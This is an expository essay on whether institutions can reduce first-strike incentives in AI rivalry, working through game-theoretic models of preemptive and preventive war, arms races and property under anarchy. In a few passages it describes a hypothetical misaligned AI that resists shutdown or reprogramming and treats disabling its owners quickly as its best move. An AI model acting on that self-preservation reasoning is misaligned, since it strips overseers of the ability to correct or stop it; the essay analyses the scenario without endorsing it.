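# Can Institutions Reduce the Incentive to Strike First in AI Competition and Conflict?

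## What a first strike is and what an institution can change

A first strike is a move meant to disable a rival, or to take a decisive lead, before the rival can do the same. Most of the literature concerns war between states and nuclear weapons, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently borrowed from it. Its central puzzle is why two sides can end up fighting when both prefer peace and neither is aggressive. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces this to the lack of any authority above states that can make and enforce law. Restraint benefits a state if the others show restraint too but may end in disaster if they do not, and every government knows that the others face the same choice.

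An institution is a set of rules, with some means of enforcing them, that changes what the parties can expect from each other. Examples include property law, an arms treaty with inspectors, and a rule that makes a company pay for the harm it causes. People have long asked whether institutions can remove the reason for states to strike first. AI raises the same question in three contests, and striking first means something different in each.

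### Three contests

Between states, a first strike is an attack on another country's AI programme. The political scientist Karl Mueller describes the possible targets in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the AI models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, covert sabotage or assassination. The motive would be fear that the rival is about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable mental work, and become far more powerful. Mueller does not assume that every rival would have this motive, because China's leaders might prefer to let American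 firms reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case an attack would be self-defeating.

Among competing AI developers, a first strike is the release of a system that its maker has not made safe, because a competitor will otherwise release one sooner. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, argues that fierce rivalry rewards companies for cutting corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. Such a release is a first move in a race rather than an attack. The rival survives intact, and much of the harm may fall on customers and bystanders. Retaliation also differs, since the obvious response is for the rival to rush out a system of its own.

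A full contest between humans and AI systems is still hypothetical. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Salib and Goldstein, considers a capable system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people do not want. Its owner has a strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The system cannot reach its goals once it is shut down, so it has reason to resist, and resistance gives people, including governments, a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side does best by disabling the other quickly.

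### Preemptive and preventive attack

A side attacks preemptively when it believes the other is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the other to be stronger later and would rather fight now. RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the standard case of preemption and calls it arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war of the last century. Preventive attacks are also rare, but less so. Examples include Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

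A state can have both motives at once. In 1914 German leaders had a preventive reason for war because they believed Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, though they overestimated its growth. Once the July crisis had begun, the general belief that attacking armies would overwhelm defending ones gave Germany, Russia and France a preemptive reason to attack.

According to RAND, the decision to strike first depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and on the first-strike advantage, which is how much better a side does by striking first than by letting the other side strike first. That advantage takes political consequences into account. In October 1973, Israel saw a considerable military advantage in hitting Egypt first but held back because the political harm would have been greater. International law adds more to the political harm of preventive attacks, which it usually rejects,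 than to that of truly preemptive ones, which it accepts as self-defence.

To prevent a preemptive strike, an institution has to calm a fear about what the other side intends this week. A preventive strike comes from fear of what the other side will be able to do years from now. An honest promise made today does not settle that fear, because leaders, as Jervis put it, "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Thomas Schelling and James Fearon built the best-known models of the two motives. An attack on a rival's AGI project would most likely be preventive, and so would switching off an AI system because its next version may be uncontrollable.

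Some first strikes are not motivated by either fear. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the US fleet from interfering with a conquest it had already planned. RAND classes such cases as opportunistic aggression. Reassuring such an aggressor achieves nothing, but punishment might still deter it.

### Two games

Game theorists write these situations as payoff tables. Two sides, A and B, each choose a move without seeing the other's choice. Each cell shows what the two sides receive, with A's number first. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

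**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A attacks** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by attacking and 10 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 4 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attack is therefore a dominant strategy, a move that is better whatever the other side does. B faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 4 each, when both could have had 10. Mutual attack is also the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each side only has to know its own payoffs for this argument to work. Even if A fully trusts B's promise of peace, A's best reply is still to attack, so there is no misunderstanding for diplomats to clear up.

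Now lower the payoff of attacking a peaceful rival from 12 to 8, perhaps because war is expensive and there is little to seize.

**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A attacks** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each could leave his post to chase a hare alone. Holding back is now the best reply to holding back, and attacking is the best reply to attacking, so the game has two equilibria, and both sides prefer the peaceful one. A's best choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to B attacking. Holding back is worth 10(1 − p) on average, and attacking is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p. The two are equal at p = 1/3, which is A's break-even belief. If p is higher, A does better by striking first. A side that has no idea what its rival will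 do, and so treats the odds as even, will therefore attack.

So an institution has to change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt it may be enough for each side to convince the other that it will hold back. Assurance is not always enough, though. Jervis remarks that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day is likely to go after the hare even when he trusts his companions. If a side that is struck unprepared loses 100 instead of getting 0, the break-even belief that the other will strike drops from a third to about 2 percent in the stag hunt. Two sides that both prefer peace would then attack if each thought the chance of the other striking was even slightly higher than that.

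### When the game repeats

Rivals usually meet more than once, and the prospect of later rounds can restrain what they do now. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit received in the next round. With δ at 0.9, ten units next round are worth nine now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reading δ instead as the probability that there will be a next round makes little mathematical difference.

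Suppose both sides in the prisoner's dilemma hold back until the other attacks, and attack in every round after that. Lasting peace is worth 10/(1 − δ) to each. A side that attacks today gets 12 now and 4 in every later round, which comes to 12 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good whenever δ is 1/4 or more, which requires only modest patience. But mutual attack is also still an equilibrium, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt, and each side's best choice again depends on what it expects the other to do.

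This reasoning fits first strikes badly in one respect, because the victim can retaliate only if it survives. Suppose a successful strike destroys B, and A then collects 9 in every later round. The discount factor required for peace rises from 1/4 to 2/3. If victory is worth 10 or more a round, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Peace also fails if both sides know which round is last. Both attack in that round, so they have no future peace to protect in the round before it and attack then too, and so on back to the first round. A race in which both sides expect the winner to dominate permanently is somewhat like this.

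### Five things an institution can do

Jervis listed the changes that make cooperation more likely in either game: larger gains from peace, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, smaller losses from being exploited, larger losses from mutual conflict, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Institutions can promote these changes in five ways.

Institutions can punish attacks. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 3 on a lone attacker cuts its payoff from 12 to 9 and turns the game into a stag hunt. A penalty of 5 on anyone who attacks makes holding back the dominant strategy. This assumes that the punisher knows whom to punish and that the penalty hurts. Mueller doubts both assumptions for AI, because sabotage and cyberattacks can be hard to trace, and a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own programme to eliminate its rival's better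 one. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI system that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little to lose from a further sanction.

Making peace more valuable also reduces the incentive to strike first. Raising the value of mutual peace from 10 to 13 turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. The break-even belief is only one in five, however, so a side that sees a higher chance of attack still does better to strike first. The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights relies on raising the value of peace in this way, with trade supplying the extra value. Jervis was sceptical of trade as a safeguard between large states, and the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

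Third, an institution can reveal what the other side is doing. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, can bring the suspicion in a stag hunt below the break-even belief. In a repeated game it also shows when to retaliate, which is why Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed the ability to tell cooperation from defection. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where evidence that the rival is cooperating only confirms that an attack would succeed. It helps in part against preventive motives. In Jervis's account, even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee the other side's future intentions, but it gives warning, and a side that will have warning can risk waiting. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that AI is hard to inspect because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable,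 and inspections close enough to tell them apart would expose industrial and military secrets.

Institutions can also reduce what a surprise attack achieves. If the side that is caught unprepared gets 3 instead of 0, the break-even belief in the stag hunt doubles from one third to two thirds. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not change, since 4 is still more than 3. Around 1960 some American analysts argued on these grounds that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missile sites. Jervis's other example is a property guarantee. White Rhodesians in the 1970s might each have stayed if most others did, but in a mass exodus the last to leave would get the least for their houses. A promise of fair payment to anyone who left, at any time, removed the reason to leave early and so made them more likely to stay. For AI, the equivalents of hardened silos are spare capacity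 and well-protected data centres. Mueller observes that most such measures give a rival little to fear, but the defender has to pay for them in advance.

Finally, rules can give both sides a shared expectation of restraint. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, describe institutions as a source of focal points, outcomes that stand out among several that would all be stable. A clear line that both governments have acknowledged can be a focal point even if nobody enforces it. But a focal point can only help governments settle on a peaceful equilibrium that already exists, and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma doesn't have one.

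The parties can produce several of these effects at once by breaking one large bargain into many small ones. Each step shows whether the other side has kept its word, and a betrayal at any step does little harm compared with the value of continuing.

### Who makes the rules count

When two companies in the same country sign a contract, a court can punish whichever one breaks it. AI developers can rely on such an outside enforcer for many purposes, at least within a single jurisdiction, but rival great powers have none. A court could also enforce ordinary sales between humans and AI systems. Salib and Goldstein concede, however, that it could not enforce a contract between the two sides not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

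An agreement that no court can enforce has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. According to Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. In the repeated game above, a side that attacks gains 2 today and loses 6 in every later round, which gives the threshold of 1/4. Many real agreements mix the two methods, and *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* argues that the best mix depends on an agreement's goals and setting.

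Some scholars doubt that institutions do any of this between states. John Mearsheimer argued that institutions have minimal influence, and that the balance of power, not NATO itself, kept Europe stable during the Cold War. Keohane and Martin replied with the modest claim that, even after accounting for power and interests, it matters whether an institution exists. They agreed with Mearsheimer that settling the question would require more empirical work.

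### Kinds of evidence

That work includes formal models, expert analyses and war games. Researchers can use a formal model to prove that a rule removes the incentive to attack under stated payoffs, but not to find out what the payoffs in a real contest are. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts people use them to explain. Expert analyses and war games add details that models leave out, such as which targets are vulnerable and what officials might do under pressure. Their results are informed judgments because the wars they examine have not happened.

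Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter changes one rule and keeps the rest fixed, but the stakes are small and no participant faces destruction. In field studies of trade, land rights and local courts, people's livelihoods and sometimes their lives are at risk, though usually under a government that could step in. The record of treaties covers the relevant kinds of rivals and weapons, but it is short, and states choose which treaties to sign, so they may have shown the same restraint without them. Preemptive wars are also so rare that their absence under a treaty proves little. The AI agreements and laws in force in late 2026 match the question most closely, but they are too new for anyone to know how they hold up when a party has a strong reason to break them.

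## Models of attack from fear and from shifting power

### A burglar on the stairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two rational rivals into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. The chapter begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, seeing this, has a reason to shoot first. Schelling worried that a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself might grow with each further round of guessing what the other man expects.

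The situation is a stag hunt. Suppose each side gets 4 if both wait, 3 if it strikes a waiting rival, 0 if it waits and the rival strikes, and 1 if both strike. If p is again the probability that the rival strikes, waiting is worth 4(1 − p) and striking is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so the two are equal when p is 50 percent. By Schelling's general rule, waiting is better as long as the odds of an attack, p/(1 − p), are lower than the loss from striking a rival who would have waited divided by the loss from waiting for a rival who strikes. Here the losses are 4 − 3 = 1 and 1 − 0 = 1, so waiting is better when the odds are below 1.

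If an enforcer punishes any side that strikes by taking 0.5 from it, the loss from striking by mistake rises to 1.5 and the loss from waiting by mistake falls to 0.5. A side should then wait unless it believes the chance of an attack is above 75 percent, the break-even belief. A fairer court that excused self-defence and penalized only a side that struck a waiting rival would raise the break-even belief to just 60 percent, because a side would face no penalty for striking if its rival struck too.

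Schelling then added fear by giving each side some chance of attacking without good reason, whether from irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know how large that chance is. Peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0, so a side again does better by striking only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to attack. If the chance of an attack without good reason is 20 percent on each side, both otherwise wait. The risk lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.64, but nobody strikes out of fear. If one side's chance rises even slightly above 50 percent, both strike for certain. The expected spiral does not occur, because guesses about what the other side expects lead to an attack only if one side already had enough reason to strike.

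A spiral does appear when the danger is a false alarm. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will react to weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival also becomes quicker to react. This process may level off or keep escalating, depending on the model's parameters. Even if it levels off, both sides would be safer if they agreed to be slower to react.

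Such an agreement is hard to check, because inspectors can count radars but cannot observe how long a president will wait to be sure an attack is real. The victim of a breach also could not seek a legal remedy, since the breach would be a nuclear war. Schelling therefore preferred measures that change the equipment. A side can visibly limit its own ability to achieve surprise, or pay for a better warning system for its rival. He compared the rivals to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and argued that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

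A side can benefit from giving up its ability to launch a surprise attack, even when its rival is dangerous. In a simplified version of Schelling's example, the rival has a 60 percent chance of attacking without good reason. For the other side, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a war in which both strike 0. If it can achieve surprise, it expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from striking and 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 from waiting, so it strikes. The rival foresees this and strikes too, which leaves both with 0. If it could not achieve surprise, striking would be worth 0, so it would wait and expect 0.1. Protecting both sides' retaliatory weapons, as Schelling wanted, also gives leaders time, because they no longer have to respond within minutes to an alarm that a seagull may have set off.

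### How a small doubt can spread

Schelling found no spiral among calculating rivals partly because he assumed both sides knew the risks. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) dropped that assumption in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their model, two governments decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of arming. Nearly all possible governments would most like neither side to arm, but a few have such low costs that they arm whatever the other side does. Governments with slightly higher costs then arm in case they are facing one of these. Governments with even higher costs arm because they may be facing either kind, and this may continue until every possible government arms.

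An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A government loses 12 if it is unarmed and its rival is armed, and gains 0.1 if it alone has the new weapons. Only governments with costs below 0.1 arm whatever the rival does, and the chance of meeting one is 1 percent. But a 1 percent risk of an armed rival makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below about 0.22, which raises the risk to 2.2 percent. The next two rounds of this reasoning raise it to 3.6 and then 5.3 percent, and it keeps growing until every government arms, even though there was only a 1 percent chance that the rival was truly aggressive.

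The chain continues until every government arms if, for every cost c, the probability that the rival's cost is c or less, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least c. An institution can break the chain by reducing that loss. If the loss falls from 12 to 8 in the example, the spread stops when about 5 percent of governments have armed. Openness can also prevent the spread. Baliga and Sjöström found that the contagion cannot start if both sides know the true preferences of just one of them.

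Baliga and Sjöström's more surprising result is that talk can help even when nobody enforces what the parties say. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. In the equilibrium they constructed, each government announces "hawk" or "dove", and the announcements reveal some information. Governments that are fairly inclined to arm say hawk, while ordinary governments and the most aggressive ones both say dove. If both say hawk, neither arms, because each has shown that it is not one of the governments that arm regardless. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove, only a government of the most aggressive type arms.

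This works because the governments in the middle do not say "dove." An ordinary government that hears "dove" therefore knows that its rival is either ordinary or one of the rare aggressors. It no longer has to fear that the rival is a middle government that will arm out of fear of aggressors. The middle governments are willing to say "hawk" because they care most about matching what the other side does, and after saying it they know what the other side will do. If the aggressors are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

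An occasional liar still deceives the other side. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to keep the German fleet at 35 percent of the British one with no intention of complying. They also note that talk cannot repair a faulty warning system and is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the more likely game when striking first brings a large advantage. In a later model, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that aggression provokes aggression when conflict does little harm to either side and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise, a tough rival makes a side more inclined to back down. So the large first-mover advantage that makes fear spread from one side to the other also tends to make reassurance ineffective.

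### Why weapons that deter can also provoke

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008; final version 2010) examined how much doubt it takes to end a lasting peace. In their model, two groups decide each period whether to attack, and peace continues until one of them does. When both groups know all the payoffs, peace can last if it is worth at least as much to each group as a surprise attack on a peaceful rival. The victim's payoff from such an attack doesn't affect this condition, because neither group expects to be attacked in a peaceful equilibrium.

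The result changes if each group estimates the value of peace with a small private error. A group then cannot be certain that its rival thinks peace is worth keeping. For two equally strong groups, however small the error, peace survives only if a group loses more by attacking a peaceful rival than by waiting when the rival is aggressive. These are Schelling's two mistakes, and the condition is equivalent to a break-even belief above 50 percent. The game with payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and 1 has a break-even belief of exactly 50 percent, and the penalty of 0.5 raises it above that level.

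Weapons affect the losses from the two mistakes, attacking a peaceful rival and waiting when the rival attacks, differently. Suppose lasting peace is worth 10, a surprise attack 7, simultaneous war 4 and suffering a surprise attack 2. A group loses 3 by attacking by mistake and 2 by waiting by mistake, so peace survives. Now both groups acquire more destructive weapons, and the three war payoffs fall to 6, 3 and −2. Attacking by mistake now loses 4 and waiting by mistake loses 5, so peace fails even though war has become worse for everyone. If the groups keep arming until any war means total ruin, it hardly matters who attacks first, so the loss from waiting by mistake falls towards zero and peace is secure again. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons helped to prevent open war between the Cold War powers while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars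 in Africa. On this account, an arms treaty should concentrate on weapons that hurt an unprepared victim much more than a prepared one, and cutting very destructive arsenals to a moderate size could make peace less secure.

Unequal strength also has two opposing effects. It always makes attack more tempting for the stronger group, but it can also calm both sides, because the stronger group has little to fear from waiting and the weaker group has little to gain from striking first. Two unequal groups may therefore stay at peace where two equal groups would fight. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

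They also studied a peacekeeper who arrives late. When both groups know all the payoffs, a promise to intervene after some delay makes war more likely, because fear of a long conflict had restrained them. When they have small doubts about the payoffs, the same promise can help, because it limits what the victim of a surprise attack loses and so reduces the pressure to strike first. It helps most in wars where the victim's position would keep getting worse. If the victim can recover and hit back effectively, intervening too late does harm even when the groups have these doubts, and the peacekeeper should stay away.

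### When no peaceful division exists

Both sides in these models lose by fighting, but the models don't specify what the sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated war as a failed bargain over something the two sides could divide. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. State A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks and 0.4 if B attacks. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from attacking, so it will not settle for less. B wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks, so it will not settle for less than 0.5. Together they demand at least 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth, so no division satisfies both.

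In general, a peaceful division exists only if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the difference is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2, so no such division exists. Suppose B protects its forces and A's chance of winning by surprise falls from 0.7 to 0.55. A now needs a share of only 0.45, and B can still concede up to 0.50, so any share for A in that range keeps the peace. With the original chances, a penalty of 0.1 on whichever side attacks would also work, by opening a range from 0.50 to 0.60.

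Even without such help, both states prefer some agreements to war. If they attack at the same moment and A wins with probability 0.55, war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, so an even split would be better for both. But A could get 0.6 by breaking the agreement and attacking alone. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers in a town with no effective sheriff, who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

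Fearon did not think that many wars start in this way. Even the European leaders of 1914, with their faith in attack, had lived in peace with the same weapons before that July, and the preemptive motive arose only late in the crisis. Fearon was even more doubtful that a stag hunt could cause a war, since two governments that only needed to coordinate could talk to each other. In his view a first-strike advantage mostly narrows the range of possible agreements, which makes other disputes harder to settle. (The results on small private doubts are a partial reply, because in those models the players have more than a coordination problem.)

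Technology and geography largely determine how big the gap is. Jervis distinguished four worlds by whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The most dangerous is the one where attack has the advantage and the weapons look the same, because a state that arms only to protect itself looks like an aggressor. If the weapons look different, states can reveal their intentions by what they buy, and they can ban the offensive kind. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable, which would make AI one of the harder cases for such a ban.

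Defensive weapons can weaken deterrence, however. Chassang and Padró i Miquel pointed out in a 2009 paper that these weapons limit retaliation, so if only one country acquires them, it has less to fear from starting a war.

Private knowledge about strength is another obstacle. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan would have gained by correcting the Russian estimate, but boasts would not have persuaded anyone. According to Fearon, explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Verification has the same problem whenever the facts that would settle a dispute would also help an attacker.

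Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of this literature in *Causes of War* describes what a mediator can do about such secrets when neither side has a first-strike advantage. If each side is unsure only about how much the other minds fighting, the mediator can guarantee peace by proposing to divide the prize in proportion to military strength. If they are unsure about each other's strength, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace, even with a court to enforce the treaty. A strong state must get a larger share, so a weak one will pretend to be strong unless claiming more carries some risk of war.

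### Power that shifts over time

A state may also attack even when it knows everything about its rival and does not expect to be attacked. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Suppose two states contest a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and a war today settles who gets both. The declining state's chance of winning a war is 0.8 today but 0.2 tomorrow. Fighting today would bring it losses worth 0.3, so its expected gain from war is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3.

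If the declining side waits, it can get at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising side needs to offer only enough to prevent a fight. Fighting then would be worth just 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 to the declining side, after the 0.15 cost of war. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.05, so the declining side attacks. It would wait if it were guaranteed a share of 0.3 tomorrow, for a total of up to 1.3. The rising side would agree to this, since it would keep 0.7 and could expect no more than 0.4 from a war today. But both sides know today that the rising side could prevent a fight tomorrow by offering only 0.05.

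Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, stated the general condition under which shifting power leads to war. A rising side can credibly promise its rival only what would be left after the rising side took as much as it could get by fighting later. War follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

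The most direct remedy is an outside enforcer who guarantees the 0.3. Without one, the parties can try to make the shift smaller. In the example, the declining side would wait if its chance of winning fell only to 0.45, because it could then count on 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 tomorrow. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would have to work this way. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack on it. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

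A penalty for starting a war also works, but if it will still apply tomorrow, it protects the rising side's future gains as well as the peace. A penalty that applies only today needs to be 0.25, which lowers the declining side's value of fighting from 1.3 to 1.05. One that also applies tomorrow needs to be 0.3, because the declining side loses the threat it could have used to obtain its last 0.05.

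The declining state in this model has no false beliefs for inspectors to correct, so they can help only by checking a limit on the rival's growth. In 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to use its growing army to push Austria aside in the Balkans, and such a promise might have weakened the German and Austrian case for war. Fearon thinks the promise was not worth proposing because it was so plainly unenforceable. He adds that fear of Russia's growing power probably did not cause the war alone, but made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

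Powell showed that the gunslingers' problem has the same structure. A state that decides not to strike shifts power to its rival by giving it the opportunity to strike first. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides care enough about the future, bargaining fails when striking first rather than second raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

Powell disagreed with the common view that prizes that seem impossible to share are a separate cause of war. A state with a 60 percent chance of winning a war could instead enter a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the whole prize, and both sides would avoid the losses of fighting. The difficulty is making the loser accept the result. He compared the lottery to arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but is of little use if the losing party can still go to court.

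When the prize is itself a source of power, each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. Dividing the bargain into small steps can help. Fearon showed in later work that such concessions need not lead to war if military strength changes smoothly with each slice of territory. The danger arises when a piece of territory cannot be divided and gives its holder a sudden advantage, as a mountain pass can. Powell calculates that the jump in strength must be fairly large to make war certain, again at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize.

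Powell also described a motive for war that requires no shift in power, which is that a state may have to arm forever to protect the peace. Suppose deterrence costs 0.3 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so that the present value of all deterrence costs is 3. A war that would remove the threat at an expected cost below 3 then looks cheaper than peace. President Eisenhower appears to have considered this argument in 1953, when he weighed a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear force. If an arms agreement cut the yearly cost of deterrence in this example to 0.1, the present value would fall to 1, and a war costing 2 would no longer look cheaper than peace.

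## Models of property and agreements without an outside enforcer

### Producing and arming

Powell took the yearly cost of deterrence as given, but economists who model anarchy have tried to explain its size. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) defines anarchy as a system, distinct from chaos, in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Each side has limited resources and cannot use what it spends on weapons to produce anything.

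Suppose two sides have 100 units each. Each spends some on arms and turns the rest into output, and they divide the total output in proportion to their arms. If neither armed, output would be 200, but either side could then take all the output by spending even a little on arms. If B spends 50 on arms, A's best reply is also 50, which leaves A with 50. Spending 40 would leave it with 48.9, and spending 60 with 49.1. Both therefore spend 50 and end with 50. Under secure property each would have kept 100, so arming halves total output even without any fighting.

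If an institution protects a fraction s of each side's output, so that only the rest can be seized, each side spends 50 × (1 − s) on arms. Even partial protection therefore reduces arms spending. If half of the output is safe, each side spends 25 and ends with 75. If 80 percent is safe, each spends 10 and ends with 90.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, derive the same proportional result and apply it to states, whose protection might come from international law, collective security or treaties. They expect the recent weakening of these rules to increase arming and the risk of war. The model cannot be used to predict by how much, because nobody can measure s directly. The world spent about 2.3 percent of its GDP on armed forces in 2023. Taken literally, the example would imply from this figure that about 95 percent of output was already safe from other states,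 but much of that safety may come from distance or nuclear weapons rather than law.

Customs, as well as rules, affect the incentive to arm. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, two sides can settle without fighting, and neither has a reason to arm if they always split the contested output equally, whatever arms each holds. This custom lasts only if war is destructive enough. If war would destroy at least half of the contested output, an equal split can hold without arms. If war would destroy only a tenth, the division must give arms at least 40 percent of the weight, or one side would do better by arming more and attacking. A way to disable a rival with little destruction would therefore make unarmed agreements harder to keep.

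Hirshleifer emphasized decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in arms turns into a lead in winnings. In the example, twice the arms brings twice the share. If it brought four times the share, each side would spend 67 on arms and keep only 33. If it brought 1.4 times the share, each would spend 33 and keep 67. Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy can last only when extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each side's income stays above what it needs to survive. If each side needed 40, both could survive the less decisive contest but not the more decisive one. Rivals who think a small lead in AI will decide the outcome believe they are in a highly decisive contest.

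Defences can make property safe without any enforcer. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) distinguishes fortifications, which only protect property, from weapons, which only take it. In a simplified version, each side builds walls before anyone can buy weapons, and a unit of weapons is a quarter as effective as a unit of wall. If each side spends 20 of its 100 units on walls, the first unit spent on weapons would capture slightly less than 1 unit of the other side's remaining 80. Neither side gains by attacking, so each keeps 80. If weapons were as effective as walls, each side would have to spend 50 on walls to deter an attack, and both would be no better off than in the original contest.

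### A side that prefers insecurity

Two equal sides both gain from secure property, but when the sides are unequal, one may lose. Skaperdas showed in 1992 that the less productive side tends to become more powerful, because it gives up less output for each unit of arms. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of resources, and A can turn each unit into 4 units of output, while B gets only 1. A then puts about 42 units into arms and B about 83. B takes two thirds of the output and ends with 167, while A ends with 83. Under secure property, A would have 400 and B only 100, so B would oppose it.

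A could give B 100 in return for its consent and still be far better off. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe similar models by Herschel Grossman, in which property owners gain by giving land to the poor or subsidising their wages, because people with more to lose spend less effort on taking what others have. But B has to believe that A will keep paying, because if B disarms first and A then stops, B can no longer use force to make A pay.

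Insecurity can also make producers refuse better technology, even when it is free, since becoming more productive weakens them in the struggle over output. Skaperdas and Vaidya's example is the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but which did not become common until the eleventh. (Historians could no doubt find other reasons for the delay.)

### Two effects of patience

Patience supports peace in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can have the opposite effect when the sides have to keep arming. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed that two fully informed rivals may go to war even though a settlement would be better for both in the short run. A side that gets ahead today finds it easier to stay ahead later, so victory is worth more to a side that cares more about the future.

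Suppose armed peace pays each side 50 a round, as in the first example. War destroys part of this round's output, leaving each side an average of 30, and eliminates the loser. The winner then has all 200 units in every later round and nobody to arm against, so a side with an even chance of winning expects 100 a round after the war. With a discount factor of δ, war is worth 30 + 100δ/(1 − δ) and armed peace is worth 50/(1 − δ). War is worth more whenever δ is above 2/7 (about 0.29), so only a side that cares very little about the future would keep the peace. At a δ of 0.9, war is worth 930 and armed peace 500.

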